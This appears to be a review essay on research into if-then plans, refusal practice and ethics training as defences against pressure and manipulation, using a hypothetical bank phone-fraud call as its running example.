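Second, the plan links the cue to the response, so people respond quickly and with little deliberation. In another set of experiments, people pressed a button whenever a number appeared on a screen, while memorising material or tracking a moving object. Some had planned to press especially fast for the number 3. They responded faster to the 3 whether the other task was easy or hard, which suggests that carrying out the plan took little mental effort.

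A plan can help even people whose self-control is badly impaired. Brandstätter and colleagues asked hospital patients withdrawing from opiates to write a short CV by the end of the day. Of those who had planned when and where to write it, 80 per cent finished, compared with none of those who had planned their lunch instead. The two groups said they were equally committed to the task.

If this works in the bank call, the woman could hang up without thinking of a counterargument or even realising that the caller is a thief.

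### Good and bad plans for the bank call

Small differences in wording could decide whether a plan is any use to her.

| Plan | Likely problem or advantage |
|---|---|
| "I will be careful with my codes." | This is a goal, with no cue and no action. |
| "If a fraudster calls, then I will hang up." | She must see through the caller before the plan can start. |
| "If a caller asks for my code, then I will not panic." | It gives her something to avoid but nothing to do. |
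| "If a caller asks for my code, then I will work out whether he is genuine." | It leaves the hard thinking for the call itself. |
| "If a caller asks for my code, then I will say 'I'll ring the bank myself' and hang up." | She can hear the cue, and she can rehearse the response. |

The third plan has a known weakness. *Setting One's Mind on Action* (Gollwitzer, 2015) cites research in which plans to suppress a reaction worked less well than plans to replace it or to ignore its cause.

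Gollwitzer also describes the planned response as competing with a person's habits, with the stronger of the two determining what the person does. Most people have a lifelong habit of being polite to officials and letting them finish. A plan that the woman ticked once on a leaflet may be weaker than that habit. She can strengthen the plan by picturing the call in detail, and a polite closing sentence makes the response conflict less with her usual manners.

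### The average effects

*Implementation intentions and goal achievement* (Gollwitzer and Sheeran, 2006) pooled 94 tests with 8,461 participants and found that if-then plans had an average effect of d = 0.65 on whether people achieved their goals. With an effect that size, a randomly chosen person with a plan would do better than a randomly chosen person without one about 68 per cent of the time. According to *Promoting the translation of intentions into action by implementation intentions*, most of the comparison groups had already formed a goal intention, so the figure mainly measures the benefit of adding a plan to a goal.

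By 2024, researchers had pooled 642 tests of such plans and found average effects from 0.27 to 0.66 across thoughts, feelings and behaviour. Plans worked better when they were in if-then form, when people were highly motivated to reach the goal, and when they rehearsed the plan. A bank that wants its customers to use such plans should therefore have them write out the full if-then sentence and repeat it to themselves. But trials that included rehearsal may have differed from the others in other ways, so rehearsal may not explain the whole difference.

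Many of these tests measured behaviour, which is a stronger outcome than most inoculation research measures. But the behaviour was often something nobody was trying to talk people out of, such as taking vitamins, recycling or attending a cancer screening, so we can infer little from the average about resistance to pressure.

### Refusing a cigarette

The best evidence on resisting pressure from another person comes from English schools. In *Effectiveness and cost-effectiveness of repeated implementation intention formation plus anti-smoking messages*, Conner, Grogan and colleagues randomly assigned 48 schools to one of two programmes, and 45 stayed in the trial. Pupils were 11 or 12 at the start. Eight times over four years, teachers in one set of schools gave pupils anti-smoking material and had them complete the sentence "If someone offers me a cigarette, then I will say…". Pupils could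 copy a suggested reply, such as "No, I don't want to get addicted", or invent one. They also ticked the places where they would not smoke. Pupils in the other schools read about homework and made plans to finish it.

The table shows the results at age 15 or 16 for the 6,155 pupils counted as never having smoked at the start.

| Outcome | Cigarette plans | Homework plans |
|---|---|---|
| Had ever smoked | 29.3% | 35.8% |
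| Smoked at least once a week | 6.3% | 7.2% |
| Breath test indicated recent smoking | 1.1% | 1.8% |

The first difference means one fewer pupil trying smoking for roughly every 15 who took part, at a cost of about $134 for each. The effect size is only about d = 0.16, a quarter of the average from 2006. The difference in weekly smoking could easily be chance, and the difference in breath tests was significant only after the researchers adjusted for pupils' backgrounds. With so few regular smokers, the trial may have been too small to detect an effect on them. Or the plans may have mostly stopped pupils who would have tried a cigarette or two and never taken up the habit.

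This trial can't separate the effect of the plans from that of the anti-smoking material, because the homework group received neither. To separate them, Conner and colleagues rely on an earlier trial with 1,338 pupils, who all read anti-smoking material and promised not to smoke. *Long-Term Effects of Implementation Intentions on Prevention of Smoking Uptake Among Adolescents* (Conner and Higgins, 2010) reports that 26 per cent of the pupils who planned how to refuse cigarettes were smoking four years later, compared with 33 per cent of the rest (d = 0.24). The planners had started with more friends who smoked, which should have made the plans look less effective than they were.

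Conner and Higgins also gave breath tests to 305 pupils and calculated a very large effect, d = 1.04. But only two of the 48 planners who took the test were classed as smokers, so a couple more smokers in that group would have shrunk the effect considerably.

One comparison group had also prepared refusals. To build their confidence, these pupils filled in what they could say in increasingly difficult situations, for example "even if my friends want me to smoke". At the end, 34 per cent of them were smoking, about the same as in the groups that had worked on homework. This doesn't prove that the if-then format made the difference, because the confidence exercise also paired situations with replies, and the planning exercise was mostly a set of boxes to tick, without a full if-then sentence. The planners' advantage may have come from the short, ready-made replies.

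Even so, these trials tested resistance to offers of cigarettes, which often come from friends. Most research on resistance training does not measure resistance to this kind of pressure, and McGuire hesitated to extend his findings to it. In the earlier trial, the effects were still present two years after pupils made their last plan, whereas the effects of prebunking often fade within weeks. Repetition probably helped, since pupils renewed their plans every few months.

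### Decisions under time pressure

A plan also has to work fast. Mendoza, Gollwitzer and Amodio (2010) tested this in *Reducing the Expression of Implicit Stereotypes* with a computer task that showed Black and white men holding either a gun or a harmless object such as a phone. Players had 630 milliseconds to press one key to shoot an armed man or another to spare an unarmed one. Without a plan, they shot unarmed Black men more often than unarmed white men.

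In the first experiment, half of the players adopted the plan "If I see a person, then I will ignore his race!" They made errors on 13 per cent of trials, compared with 17 per cent for players without a plan, and were no slower to respond. They shot fewer unarmed men but about as many armed ones. If shooting an armed man counts as a hit and shooting an unarmed man as a false alarm, the two groups' average error rates imply that d′, a measure of how well players told armed men from unarmed ones, was about 2.3 with the plan and 1.9 without it. The plan apparently improved players' judgement rather than just making them more reluctant to shoot.

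The second experiment compared an if-then plan with a plain goal. Some players told themselves "If I see a person with a gun, then I will shoot!" and made a matching plan for harmless objects. Others adopted the same rules without the if-then wording. Players with if-then plans made errors on 11 per cent of trials. Averaging the published rates gives 13.5 per cent for players with a plain goal and about 15 per cent for those with neither. Mendoza and colleagues found that if-then planners did significantly better than the other two groups combined, and that a plain goal did not significantly help. But the gap between if-then planners and players with a plain goal is small, and the combined comparison does not test it separately.

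*Bringing automatic stereotyping under control* reports a similar result from three experiments in which people planned to think a thought that contradicted a stereotype whenever they saw a Black person. In all of this work, the pressure came from a time limit. The players were not given arguments or false claims, such as that a gun was a phone.

Trials with a human persuader are rare. The closest to a test of conformity is an experiment published by Gollwitzer and Brandstätter in 1997, in which an actor made a series of racist remarks. People who had planned when to object spoke up sooner than people who only intended to object. A plan can therefore help people start an awkward confrontation, but these participants had already decided to object, and the actor was not trying to talk them out of it.

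There seem to be few, if any, trials of if-then plans against phishing, phone fraud or temptations to cheat. With cheating, psychologists also disagree about what a plan would have to overcome. *Intuitive or deliberative dishonesty* describes one theory that people are honest by instinct and have to make an effort to lie, and another that they are dishonest by instinct and have to make an effort to be honest. If the first theory is right, a plan could help by getting people to respond before they have time to invent excuses. If the second is right, the plan has to work faster than the impulse to cheat.

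### Large trials with small effects

Planning has often disappointed in large trials. In one, 877 members of a gym in the American Midwest filled in a timetable. Half marked the days and hours when they would exercise over the next two weeks, and the others marked when they had exercised over the previous two. The planners intended to go seven times on average but went 2.3 times, compared with 2.6 for the others. After adjustment for earlier attendance, the results ruled out planning having increased attendance by more than about 2 per cent.

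The planners were more than twice as likely to go to the gym on a day they had chosen as on any other, so they had taken the planning seriously. But they may just have written down the days they would have gone anyway. *Do Planning Prompts Increase Gym Attendance?*, which describes a later trial with 780 gym members, notes that a prompt can also change when people act without changing how often they do.

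Planning did little better in online education. Before a course began, students described when and how they would fit the work into their lives. Earlier research in a handful of courses had produced impressive results, and the team expected the larger trial to be a "slam dunk", according to *Massive Study of Online Teaching Ends With Surprising — and ‘Deflating’ — Result* (Young, 2020). In *Scaling up behavioral science interventions in online education*, Kizilcec, Reich and colleagues (2020) tested planning and other short exercises with about 250,000 students on 247 courses at Harvard, MIT and Stanford. They concluded that using such exercises across many kinds of course can cut their average effect to about a tenth of its original size.

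These results are less relevant to the bank call than they seem, because someone who skips the gym on Tuesday can go on Wednesday, but the woman has to answer the caller now. In a 2011 trial of flu vaccination, Katherine Milkman and colleagues found that a planning prompt helped at sites with a single vaccination day but not at sites with several. Planning may work best when people have only one chance to act. The gym members and students also planned when to do something, whereas the pupils in the smoking trials planned how to respond to another person's behaviour.

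Publication bias could explain part of the gap between the early averages and the later trials. The 94 tests in the 2006 meta-analysis averaged 90 participants each. With 45 people in each of two groups, a difference is statistically significant only if it reaches about d = 0.42. If researchers mainly publish significant results, small trials mostly appear in print when their effects look large, which raises the average. But the large trials also used different tasks and often weaker forms of planning, so their smaller effects don't prove bias.

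The size of the effect may also depend on how researchers measure behaviour. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Mental Contrasting With Implementation Intentions* cites a review of planning and health in which effects ranged from 0.14 to 0.37 on objective measures and from 0.19 to 0.77 on self-reports. Gollwitzer and Sheeran had found no such difference, with averages of 0.67 for objective measures and 0.65 for self-reports. But their studies covered far more than health, and a key press in a laboratory, which counts as an objective measure, may be much easier to change than smoking or exercise, so 0.2 is a safer guess for a bank than 0.65.

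### Losing the goal

Gollwitzer notes that if-then plans work best when people are strongly committed to both the goal and the plan. But a meta-analysis of 66 studies found that making a plan had a negligible effect on how committed people were to their goals or how confident they were of reaching them.

This gives a thief two ways to defeat the plan. He can tell the woman that hanging up will let the payment go through, which makes the plan seem to work against her goal of protecting her money. Or he can give her a new goal that the plan doesn't serve, such as helping the police catch a dishonest bank employee.

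Inoculation could protect the goal behind an if-then plan, which prepares the action needed to reach it. If the woman has read why a bank does not need her code to stop a payment, she has less reason to abandon her plan when the caller claims the bank needs it. The smoking trials similarly combined reasons with plans. Nobody appears to have tested whether a refutation and a plan together protect people from fraud better than either alone.

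A thief can also give his victim an if-then plan, such as "If the bank asks what the transfer is for, then say you're paying a builder." The plan would then help her deceive the bank employee trying to protect her, because the method strengthens whatever response is attached to the cue, whether or not it is in her interest.

### The disguised cue

If-then plans work only if people recognise the cue, and this is their most serious limit. In the smoking trials, people could easily recognise a cigarette, and in the shooting task, the gun was visible on the screen. But a thief chooses what his victim hears, so he can avoid the words she is listening for.

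Suppose the woman has planned to hang up if a caller asks for her code. The thief may instead ask her to read out the "cancellation number" the bank has just sent, to type it into her keypad for an automated security check, or to approve a request in her banking app. Her plan was meant for requests like these, but they don't look like the one she imagined.

The way plans direct attention could make this worse. Gollwitzer and Oettingen describe experiments by Webb and Sheeran in which planners noticed more of their chosen cues without responding by mistake to similar ones. That precision is useful if her real bank rings about something harmless, but a thief would use a similar cue, such as "cancellation number". In another experiment, people listened to a story and had to pick out five-letter words. Those who had made plans for the words "Laura" and "mouse" responded better to these two but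 less well to the other five-letter words. A customer listening for "code" might therefore be slower to notice other signs of fraud. Picking out words in a story is very different from answering the phone, though, so the size of this risk is unknown.

Even a warning from somebody else may not be enough. *SCRIPTMIND* (2026) took people through a staged phone scam and measured their suspicion at each stage. The 30 people who received a single warning were slightly more suspicious on average than those who received none, but the difference (d = 0.25) was not significant. The experiment was too small to rule out a useful effect, and the warning came without a plan. Still, the result gives little reason to think that people will spot the right moment unaided.

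One remedy is to base the cue on what the caller wants, whatever the caller calls it. "If a caller wants any number, approval or payment from me" covers the cancellation number and the banking app as well as the code. The broader cue will catch more thieves, but also more honest callers, such as a dentist's receptionist taking a deposit. Language models trained to recall written safety rules have a similar difficulty, because a rule only helps against a disguised request if the model recognises that the rule applies.

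Another remedy is to use a feeling as the cue. Keller, Gollwitzer and Sheeran explain in *Changing Behavior Using the Model of Action Phases* that the critical situation in a plan can be inside a person as well as outside. *Promoting the Self-Regulation of Stress in Health Care Providers* gives an example of a plan for a worker tempted to tell off a patient. If she feels too weak to control the urge, she reminds herself to step back and stay calm. The woman's version might be "If I feel rushed on the phone, then I will say I'll ring back, and I will hang up."

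The feeling of being rushed has one advantage over the caller's words as a cue. A thief can call the code whatever he likes, but he will find it hard not to rush her if he needs her to act before she checks his story. The same plan would work against a caller who wants her to move her savings to a "safe account", or one who claims to be a grandson in trouble.

But feelings are less reliable cues than words. The woman can hear whether somebody has asked for a number, but she may be too absorbed in the supposed theft to notice that she feels rushed until the call is over. If she does notice, the thief's story already explains the feeling, since anyone would feel rushed while a criminal was emptying their account. Feeling rushed is also as rough a sign of dishonesty as the urgent language that prebunking teaches people to notice, because a genuine warning can make her feel rushed and a patient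 thief may not.

There is little direct evidence for choosing between the two kinds of cue. *Staying on track* (Bayer, Gollwitzer and Achtziger, 2010) tested plans against disruptive inner states, and Gollwitzer reports that such plans protected people's work from self-doubt and unhelpful moods. But these plans specified how to continue with the task, for example by starting the second part as soon as the first was finished, and did not require people to notice the mood.

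The woman could apply the same idea by choosing a cue that comes before any request or feeling, such as "If anyone phones me about my account, then I will hang up and ring the number on my card." She would not have to recognise manipulation, because she would treat every such call as suspect and ask the bank's staff whether it was real. This would take a few minutes each time. A thief can still get round the plan by not mentioning her account, for instance by posing as a courier who needs the number on her phone before he can deliver a parcel.

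## Refusal practice and ethics training

An if-then plan prepares a person to give one response to one cue. Schools, universities, armies and police forces usually run broader courses, in which people rehearse saying no or learn what is right and why. Some researchers judge these courses by a test at the end. Others ask people months later what they have done or what has happened to them. A few use records kept for other purposes, such as restaurant receipts, disciplinary files and police reports.

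### From inoculation to refusal practice

McGuire's students defended their beliefs in writing. In the 1970s, Richard Evans and other psychologists applied the idea in schools, where the pressure was likely to come from a friend offering a cigarette. The US National Institute on Drug Abuse (NIDA, 1985) called this approach "social inoculation" and noted that researchers developed it for smoking before applying it to other drugs.

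Teachers had previously relied on facts about disease. Flay (2009), in *The promise of long-term effectiveness of school-based smoking prevention programs*, explains that pupils learned these facts but smoked no less, and that the lessons occasionally made things worse. The new lessons were based on the assumption that children smoke because they don't know how to answer pressure to try it. A pupil might hear a mild version of that pressure, such as a classmate calling non-smokers babies, then practise a reply silently and later aloud in a role-play. Most courses also corrected the belief that nearly every teenager smokes, and explained how cigarette adverts work. Researchers call this combination the social-influences approach.

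Unlike McGuire's method, which is meant to protect a belief, refusal practice is also meant to protect behaviour. A pupil can be certain that smoking is harmful and still take the cigarette because refusing is embarrassing, so pupils practise refusing as well as arguing. The lessons include so much besides a weak attack and a reply that their results can't show much about inoculation alone. *Persuading Others to Avoid Persuasion* cites a purer test, a 1992 study in which Michael Pfau and colleagues gave an inoculation treatment to American seventh-graders, aged about 12. The treatment made them more resistant to taking up smoking only if they had low self-esteem, and a benefit confined to one subgroup may well be due to chance.

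Flay reports a meta-analysis by Hwang and colleagues of 65 smoking programmes, which shows how the effects changed after the lessons stopped. The figures are effect sizes, and a dash means Flay gives none.

| Outcome | Soon after the programme | At the next follow-up | After three years or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 0.53 | 0.19 | – |
| Attitudes | 0.22 | 0.10 | – |
| Skills | 0.22 | 0.09 | – |
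| Smoking | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.09 |

The next follow-up came after about a year for knowledge, attitudes and skills, and after one to three years for smoking.

Knowledge rose most and faded fastest, as expected from the ladder of outcomes. More surprisingly, the effect on smoking outlasted the effect on the skills that were supposed to produce it. Perhaps children who turn down their first few cigarettes end up with friends who don't smoke and rarely need the skills again. Or perhaps researchers did long-term follow-ups mainly on programmes that had looked promising.

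Another meta-analysis in Flay's review, by Nan Tobler and colleagues, found an effect of 0.17 for lessons in which pupils took an active part and 0.05 for lessons in which they mostly listened.

### Sixty-five lessons and no effect

The most ambitious test of the approach found no effect. Arthur Peterson and colleagues at a cancer research centre in Seattle began the trial in 40 Washington state school districts in 1984 and published the results in *Hutchinson Smoking Prevention Project* (2000). They assigned whole districts at random, which kept the two groups of pupils from mixing, and followed 8,388 children from third grade, when they were eight or nine, until two years after high school.

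Half of the districts taught 65 lessons over eight years. Fred Hutch's *Landmark School-Based 'Social Influences' Smoking-Prevention Program Found Not to Work* (2000) describes some of them. Third-graders put on puppet plays about second-hand smoke, seventh- and eighth-graders practised turning down tobacco in role-plays, and ninth-graders re-enacted lawsuits against cigarette companies. Over 99 per cent of the assigned teachers taught the course, and observers judged that teachers got the main ideas across in 80 per cent of the lessons they watched.

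In the last year of school, 24.4 per cent of the girls who had taken the course smoked every day, compared with 24.7 per cent of the other girls. Among boys, the figures were 26.3 and 26.7 per cent. Two years later, about 29 per cent of each group smoked daily, according to Education Week (2001). By then, the researchers still had answers from 94 per cent of the original children, so children leaving the study can hardly explain the result.

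Peterson called the findings definitive, but for each sex the margin of error includes a true reduction of 4 or 5 percentage points at the end of school. That would be an effect of about d = 0.15, larger than the average long-term effect in the table above. The trial therefore rules out a big benefit, but not the small one that earlier research suggests.

Flay mainly objects that the researchers never reported the short-term results. If the eighth-grade role-plays didn't make pupils better at refusing cigarettes, the lessons were poor and the trial is weak evidence about the approach. If pupils did improve, the problem is that the effect didn't last. A passage in the National Academies' *Ending the Tobacco Problem* (2007) goes further and calls the findings "impossible to interpret" for the same reason. Flay was not a neutral critic, since he had developed and tested lessons of this kind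 himself.

The complaint is a fair theoretical point, but it matters much less to a school deciding whether to spend eight years on the lessons. The control districts also kept teaching their usual lessons about smoking, some of which may have included refusal practice, so the trial measured what the longer course added to those lessons. *Comparing effects of tobacco use prevention modalities* notes that the trial covered mostly small, rural, majority-white schools.

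### D.A.R.E.

Drug Abuse Resistance Education (D.A.R.E.) took refusal lessons to far more children. It began in Los Angeles in 1983 as a joint project of the police and a school district. A police officer visited a class once a week for 17 weeks to teach children about drugs and how to resist pressure to take them. By 2007, more than three quarters of American school districts had a D.A.R.E. programme.

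Ennett, Tobler and colleagues (1994), in *How effective is drug abuse resistance education?*, pooled eight rigorous evaluations of D.A.R.E. and found an average effect on drug use of 0.06, well below that of more interactive programmes. Pan and Bai (2009), in *A Multivariate Approach to a Meta-Analytic Review*, combined 20 studies and found an effect on drug use of d = 0.05, which means a randomly chosen D.A.R.E. pupil would do better than a randomly chosen pupil outside the programme about 51 per cent of the time. The average effect on attitudes, self-esteem and resistance to peer pressure was 0.10, and it was smaller in studies with longer follow-ups or more careful statistics.

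The benefits did not emerge later either. *Project DARE* (Lynam, Milich and colleagues, 1999) followed up 1,002 people at age 20 who had taken either D.A.R.E. or an ordinary drug education course in sixth grade. The two groups differed little in drug use, attitudes or self-esteem, and no difference favoured D.A.R.E.

Parents and teachers nevertheless rated the programme highly. Adults can see that an officer is good with children without knowing whether a child will accept a joint five years later. These results concern the original curriculum. *D.A.R.E./keepin’ it REAL elementary curriculum* reports that in 2012 D.A.R.E.'s scientific advisers recommended replacing it with keepin' it REAL.

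Refusal practice might fail when the child doesn't want to refuse. A 13-year-old who thinks smoking will make him popular has no use for a polite way of declining. *School-based smoking prevention programs with the promise of long-term effects* describes a trial that compared refusal practice with lessons correcting pupils' ideas about how many of their classmates smoked or drank. The versions that corrected those ideas, with or without refusal practice, did best. The woman in the bank call, by contrast, does not want to give a thief her code.

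### Twelve hours of practised resistance

Refusal training has worked against a much more serious threat, sexual assault. In *Efficacy of a Sexual Assault Resistance Program for University Women*, Senn, Eliasziw and colleagues (2015) randomly assigned 893 first-year students at three Canadian universities to either a 12-hour course or a short session that offered brochures about sexual assault.

The course had four three-hour units. In the first, women learned to judge the risk of assault by men they knew and to find ways to reduce a man's advantages. The second covered the emotional barriers to admitting that a situation has become dangerous, especially when the man is a friend, and had them practise resisting verbal pressure. In the third, they spent two hours on physical self-defence against larger attackers. The last covered their own sexual values and wishes, and how to talk about them.

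A year later, the researchers asked about specific experiences instead of asking whether the women had been raped, because many victims do not use that word. "Coercion" here means a man obtained sex through pressure or manipulation, such as threatening to end the relationship. Rape involved force, threats of force, or incapacitation by drugs or alcohol.

| Experience during the year | Course | Brochures | Reduction in risk (95% interval) |
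|---|---|---|---|
| Completed rape | 5.2% | 9.8% | 46% (7 to 69) |
| Attempted rape | 3.4% | 9.3% | 63% (33 to 80) |
| Coercion | 10.5% | 13.9% | 24% (−11 to 48) |
| Attempted coercion | 14.5% | 22.6% | 36% (16 to 51) |
| Non-consensual sexual contact | 25.8% | 39.1% | 34% (15 to 49) |

For every 22 women who took the course, one fewer was raped within the year. The difference in completed rape is about d = 0.38, more than twice the effect of the if-then plans for refusing cigarettes. The benefit lasted the whole year without a booster, but the interval is wide, so the true benefit could be much smaller.

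Attempted rapes fell even more than completed rapes, which suggests that women recognised the danger sooner and left, or stopped the man at an earlier stage. If the course had only taught women to fight off an attacker, some completed rapes would have become attempted ones, and attempts might have risen.

The researchers had to rely on the women's own reports, and the women knew which group they were in. Women who had taken a course in resistance might have been ashamed to report an assault, which would make the course look more effective than it was. But learning what counts as assault could also have led them to report more. Shame seems unlikely to have cut reports of attempted rape by almost two thirds.

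The course did not have a statistically significant effect on coercion, the outcome closest to manipulation. Senn and colleagues suggest that coercion happens more often in longer relationships, whereas the course concentrated on acquaintances and new partners. When a partner keeps asking or threatens to leave, there is also no single moment when the danger becomes obvious. The result doesn't rule out a useful reduction, and attempted coercion did fall. Still, the evidence is weakest for the kind of pressure a thief puts on the woman with the passcode.

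Several earlier courses for women had failed, or had stopped working after about two months. Senn and colleagues' course was longer, included more practice, and spent less time on "assertive communication" and more on stepping up resistance when a man ignored the first refusal. A bank customer needs the same lesson, because a thief who hears "I'd rather not" will try again. Because the new course differed from the earlier ones in all these ways at once, the trial can't show which change mattered.

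### Ethics lessons and test scores

Unlike refusal practice, ethics courses assume that people do wrong partly because they fail to notice a moral question or reason badly about it.

Two meta-analyses from 2009 found modest gains from ethics training on the outcomes teachers usually measure. Ethan Waples and colleagues pooled 25 business ethics programmes and reported an average effect of d = 0.29. Alison Antes and colleagues found d = 0.42 for courses in scientific ethics. The pooled studies mostly tested knowledge, awareness or moral judgement. In a typical test, students read about a dilemma and decide which considerations matter most.

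Someone who does well on such a test has shown that she can reason about a dilemma when she is told it is one. That is useful, but a corrupt manager will present falsifying the accounts as routine work, for example by saying that the figures need tidying up before Friday. Expertise in ethics also may not improve behaviour. The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust compared ethics professors with other academics on matters from voting to answering students' emails, and found that the two groups behaved much the same.

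### Ethics lessons and conduct

Few researchers have studied how ethics students behave outside the classroom. In one study that did, published in 2020, Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer assigned 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes to study the ethics of either eating meat or giving to charity. Each student read an article on the topic, could watch a video about it, and took part in a 50-minute discussion.

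Afterwards, 43 per cent of the students who had studied meat agreed that eating meat from factory farms was unethical, compared with 29 per cent of the others. The researchers obtained 13,642 receipts from campus restaurants for 495 of the students. Counting only purchases of at least $4.99, the share containing meat fell from 52 to 45 per cent among students who had studied meat and stayed at 52 per cent among those who had studied charity.

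The study is unusually good evidence that a single class can change what people do, because it used purchase receipts rather than students' own reports. But nobody was pressing the students to buy a burger, and they could easily choose something else while the argument was still fresh in their minds. The study also can't separate the effect of the argument from that of the video or classmates' opinions, and it doesn't cover what the students ate elsewhere.

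Financial advisers face stronger temptations, since bad advice can earn them money. In *Can ethics be taught?*, Kowaleski, Sutherland and Vetter (2020) used a 2010 change to an American qualifying exam that shifted some coverage from rules and ethics to technical material. They compared advisers who worked for the same employer in the same place and year but had passed different versions. Those whose exam covered more ethics were about a quarter less likely to commit misconduct.

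The researchers think the exam changed advisers' idea of acceptable conduct, not only their knowledge of particular rules. Advisers who had passed the older version were also more likely to leave their employer during a scandal. Sutherland told MIT Sloan, the business school where he works, that ethics training can make people care more about their reputation and feel worse about misconduct.

However, the advisers weren't randomly assigned to an exam. Those who took the older version entered the profession earlier, around the financial crisis, and may have differed in ways that comparing advisers within one office doesn't control for. The study also counts only misconduct that came to light, so if the older exam made some advisers better at hiding misconduct, it would appear to have improved their ethics. Better concealment seems unlikely to explain the whole difference, particularly since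 the same advisers were more likely to leave a troubled firm.

The pressure is even greater in combat. Christopher Warner and colleagues (2011) evaluated ethics training for an American infantry brigade in Iraq, midway through a 15-month deployment. Leaders showed film clips and discussed them with their soldiers. The researchers surveyed 397 soldiers before the training and another 421 three months after it. The share who reported unnecessarily damaging or destroying private property fell from 13.6 to 5.0 per cent. The share who said they would report a comrade for mistreating a non-combatant rose from 36.0 to 58.9 per cent.

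These are large changes, but the whole brigade took the training, so there was no untrained comparison group. The amount of combat a soldier had seen was the best predictor of unethical conduct, and violence in Iraq was declining at the time, so less combat could account for some of the fall. The surveys were anonymous, but soldiers who had just heard their commander condemn looting may still have been slower to admit to it. Soldiers who said they would report a comrade might not do so when they had to face their unit afterwards.

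A much simpler idea was to remind people of morality just before they are tempted. In a well-known 2008 experiment, Nina Mazar, On Amir and Dan Ariely asked some students to write down as many of the Ten Commandments as they could, and others to list ten books they had read at school. The students then solved number puzzles for money, and some reported their own scores without anyone checking. Recalling the commandments appeared to stop students from cheating.

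Bruno Verschuere and colleagues (2018) repeated the experiment in 25 laboratories with 5,786 participants. Among those who could cheat, people who had recalled the commandments claimed to have solved 0.11 more puzzles than people who had listed books, with an interval from −0.09 to 0.31. The difference was tiny and the opposite of what was predicted. The result counts against only this particular reminder, but the original experiment was the most often cited evidence that reminders work.

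### Teaching people how situations work

Another kind of course explains the circumstances in which people fail to act on their values, without trying to change those values. The best-known example comes from bystander research by Bibb Latané and John Darley, who found in the late 1960s that people are less likely to help in an emergency when others are present. Each person sees the others doing nothing and concludes that nothing is wrong, or assumes that somebody else will step in.

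In 1978, Arthur Beaman and colleagues tested whether learning about bystander research makes people more helpful. Some students attended a lecture on it and others did not. Two weeks later, in what seemed to be an unrelated study, each student came across a person slumped on the floor while another passer-by, who was working for the researchers, ignored them. About 43 per cent of the students who had heard the lecture stopped to help, compared with 25 per cent of the rest.

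The result is stronger than most in this field because the students did not know they were being tested and the lecture had not told them to expect a slumped stranger. But the experiment was small, the delay was only two weeks, and more than half of the students who had heard the lecture still walked past. The pressure was also passive, since the other passer-by ignored the person on the floor but did not urge the student to do the same.

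Stanley Milgram's experiments of the early 1960s would provide a harder test. An experimenter in a lab coat told volunteers to give another person increasingly severe electric shocks, which were in fact fake. In the best-known version, 26 of 40 volunteers went to the maximum of 450 volts. A thief who poses as a bank's security officer relies on the same deference to authority. Teachers often hope that students who learn about the experiments will be quicker to defy a harmful order.

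There seems to be no sound published test of that hope. Obedience researchers have usually tried to exclude people who already know about the experiments. When Jerry Burger partly repeated Milgram's experiment in 2009, he excluded anyone who had taken more than two psychology courses, because they might recognise the set-up. A proper trial would have to teach a random half of a class about Milgram and, weeks later, have a different authority give the students a different harmful order, without the students connecting the two. An ethics committee would also have to approve it. Beaman's result makes it plausible that the lesson would help a little, but ignoring a passive bystander is much easier than disobeying someone who insists.

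### Police decisions under stress

The best evidence that training can improve decisions under pressure comes from the Chicago police. Dube, MacArthur and Shah argued in *A Cognitive View of Policing* (2023) that officers sometimes use force or make needless arrests because fear, anger and haste make them settle on one interpretation of a situation. An officer may assume that a glint in a man's hand is a gun, or that a teenager who runs away is hiding a crime when he is only scared.

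Their course consisted of four four-hour sessions, usually several weeks apart. Officers learned to notice when they were getting angry or frightened, and practised breathing exercises while listening to distressing radio calls. They studied common errors such as assuming the worst or taking an insult personally. To counter these, they learned to describe a scene as a camera would record it, without guessing at motives, and to ask what they could be missing.

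The officers then practised in about 12 simulator exercises with life-sized people on a screen, whose replies a trainer controlled. Roughly 60 per cent of the scenarios involved a threat. After each one, the trainer asked the officer what he had thought was happening, what evidence he had, and which other explanations he had considered. This debriefing was the main new part of the training, since Chicago recruits already used simulators.

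The researchers randomly selected 1,059 of 2,070 officers for the course. The rest received other police training, which makes this a tougher comparison than no training. The table shows results from police records for the first four months. The figures for officers who took the course are the average for those who didn't, minus the estimated effect.

| Outcome per month | Untrained | Trained | Change |
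|---|---|---|---|
| Uses of non-lethal force per 1,000 officers | 38 | 29 | −23% |
| Discretionary arrests per 1,000 officers | 37 | 28.5 | −23% |
| Days off through injury, per officer | 1.2 | 0.6 | About −50% |

"Discretionary arrests" here means arrests for offences such as disobeying an officer or disorderly conduct, where irritation may play a part. Across all offences, arrests of Black people fell by 11 per cent, with no detectable change for other groups, although the course hardly mentioned race.

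Trained officers' overall activity, including traffic stops, citations and recovered guns, did not fall, which suggests that doing less doesn't explain these results. In a simulator test after the course, they were more likely than untrained officers to shoot people who posed a deadly threat, and no more likely to shoot people who didn't. They seem to have become better at recognizing threats, rather than simply more trusting or more willing to shoot, although they had also had more practice on the simulator. In another test, with photographs of ambiguous scenes, they recalled more evidence against the interpretation they had chosen. They also decided faster, which surprised the researchers.

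The effects seem to have weakened over time. Over the full year, uses of force fell by 12 per cent and discretionary arrests by 18 per cent. The estimates for the later months were too imprecise to show when the effects began to fade. Dube and colleagues conclude that officers would need refresher courses. The course cost at most $864 per officer, less than the $1,062 they estimate it saved through fewer injuries.

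These officers learned to resist their own first impressions. The trial did not test resistance to a persuader, because nobody was trying to deceive them. But a thief who phones a bank customer and claims to be from "the security department" also relies on her first impression, and he is less likely to succeed if she stops to consider another explanation for the call.

### What the successful courses had in common

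The table groups the courses by the kind of evidence on conduct.

| Course | Length | Latest measurement | Change in conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Participants' own reports** | | | |
| Hutchinson smoking lessons | 65 lessons over 8 years | 2 years after school | None detected |
| D.A.R.E., original version | 17 lessons | Up to 10 years | Close to none |
| Sexual assault resistance | 12 hours | 1 year | Fewer assaults, coercion uncertain |
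| Battlefield ethics | Film clips and discussion | 3 months | Less misconduct, no control group |
| **Staged tests** | | | |
| Ten Commandments reminder | A few minutes | At once | None detected |
| Bystander lecture | One lecture | 2 weeks | More helping |
| **Records of everyday conduct** | | | |
| Meat ethics | A reading and one discussion | Weeks | Less meat bought |
| Police decision training | 16 hours | 1 year | Less force, with signs of fading |
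| Advisers' exam | Private study | Years | Less misconduct, not randomised |

Course length alone does not explain the results. The longest course had no measurable effect, while a single class changed what students bought for lunch. Know Your Body, an American health programme with 384 lessons, cut smoking sharply in one community but not in another. Length probably matters when people need to learn a skill, as in self-defence, and much less when they only need a reason to choose differently.

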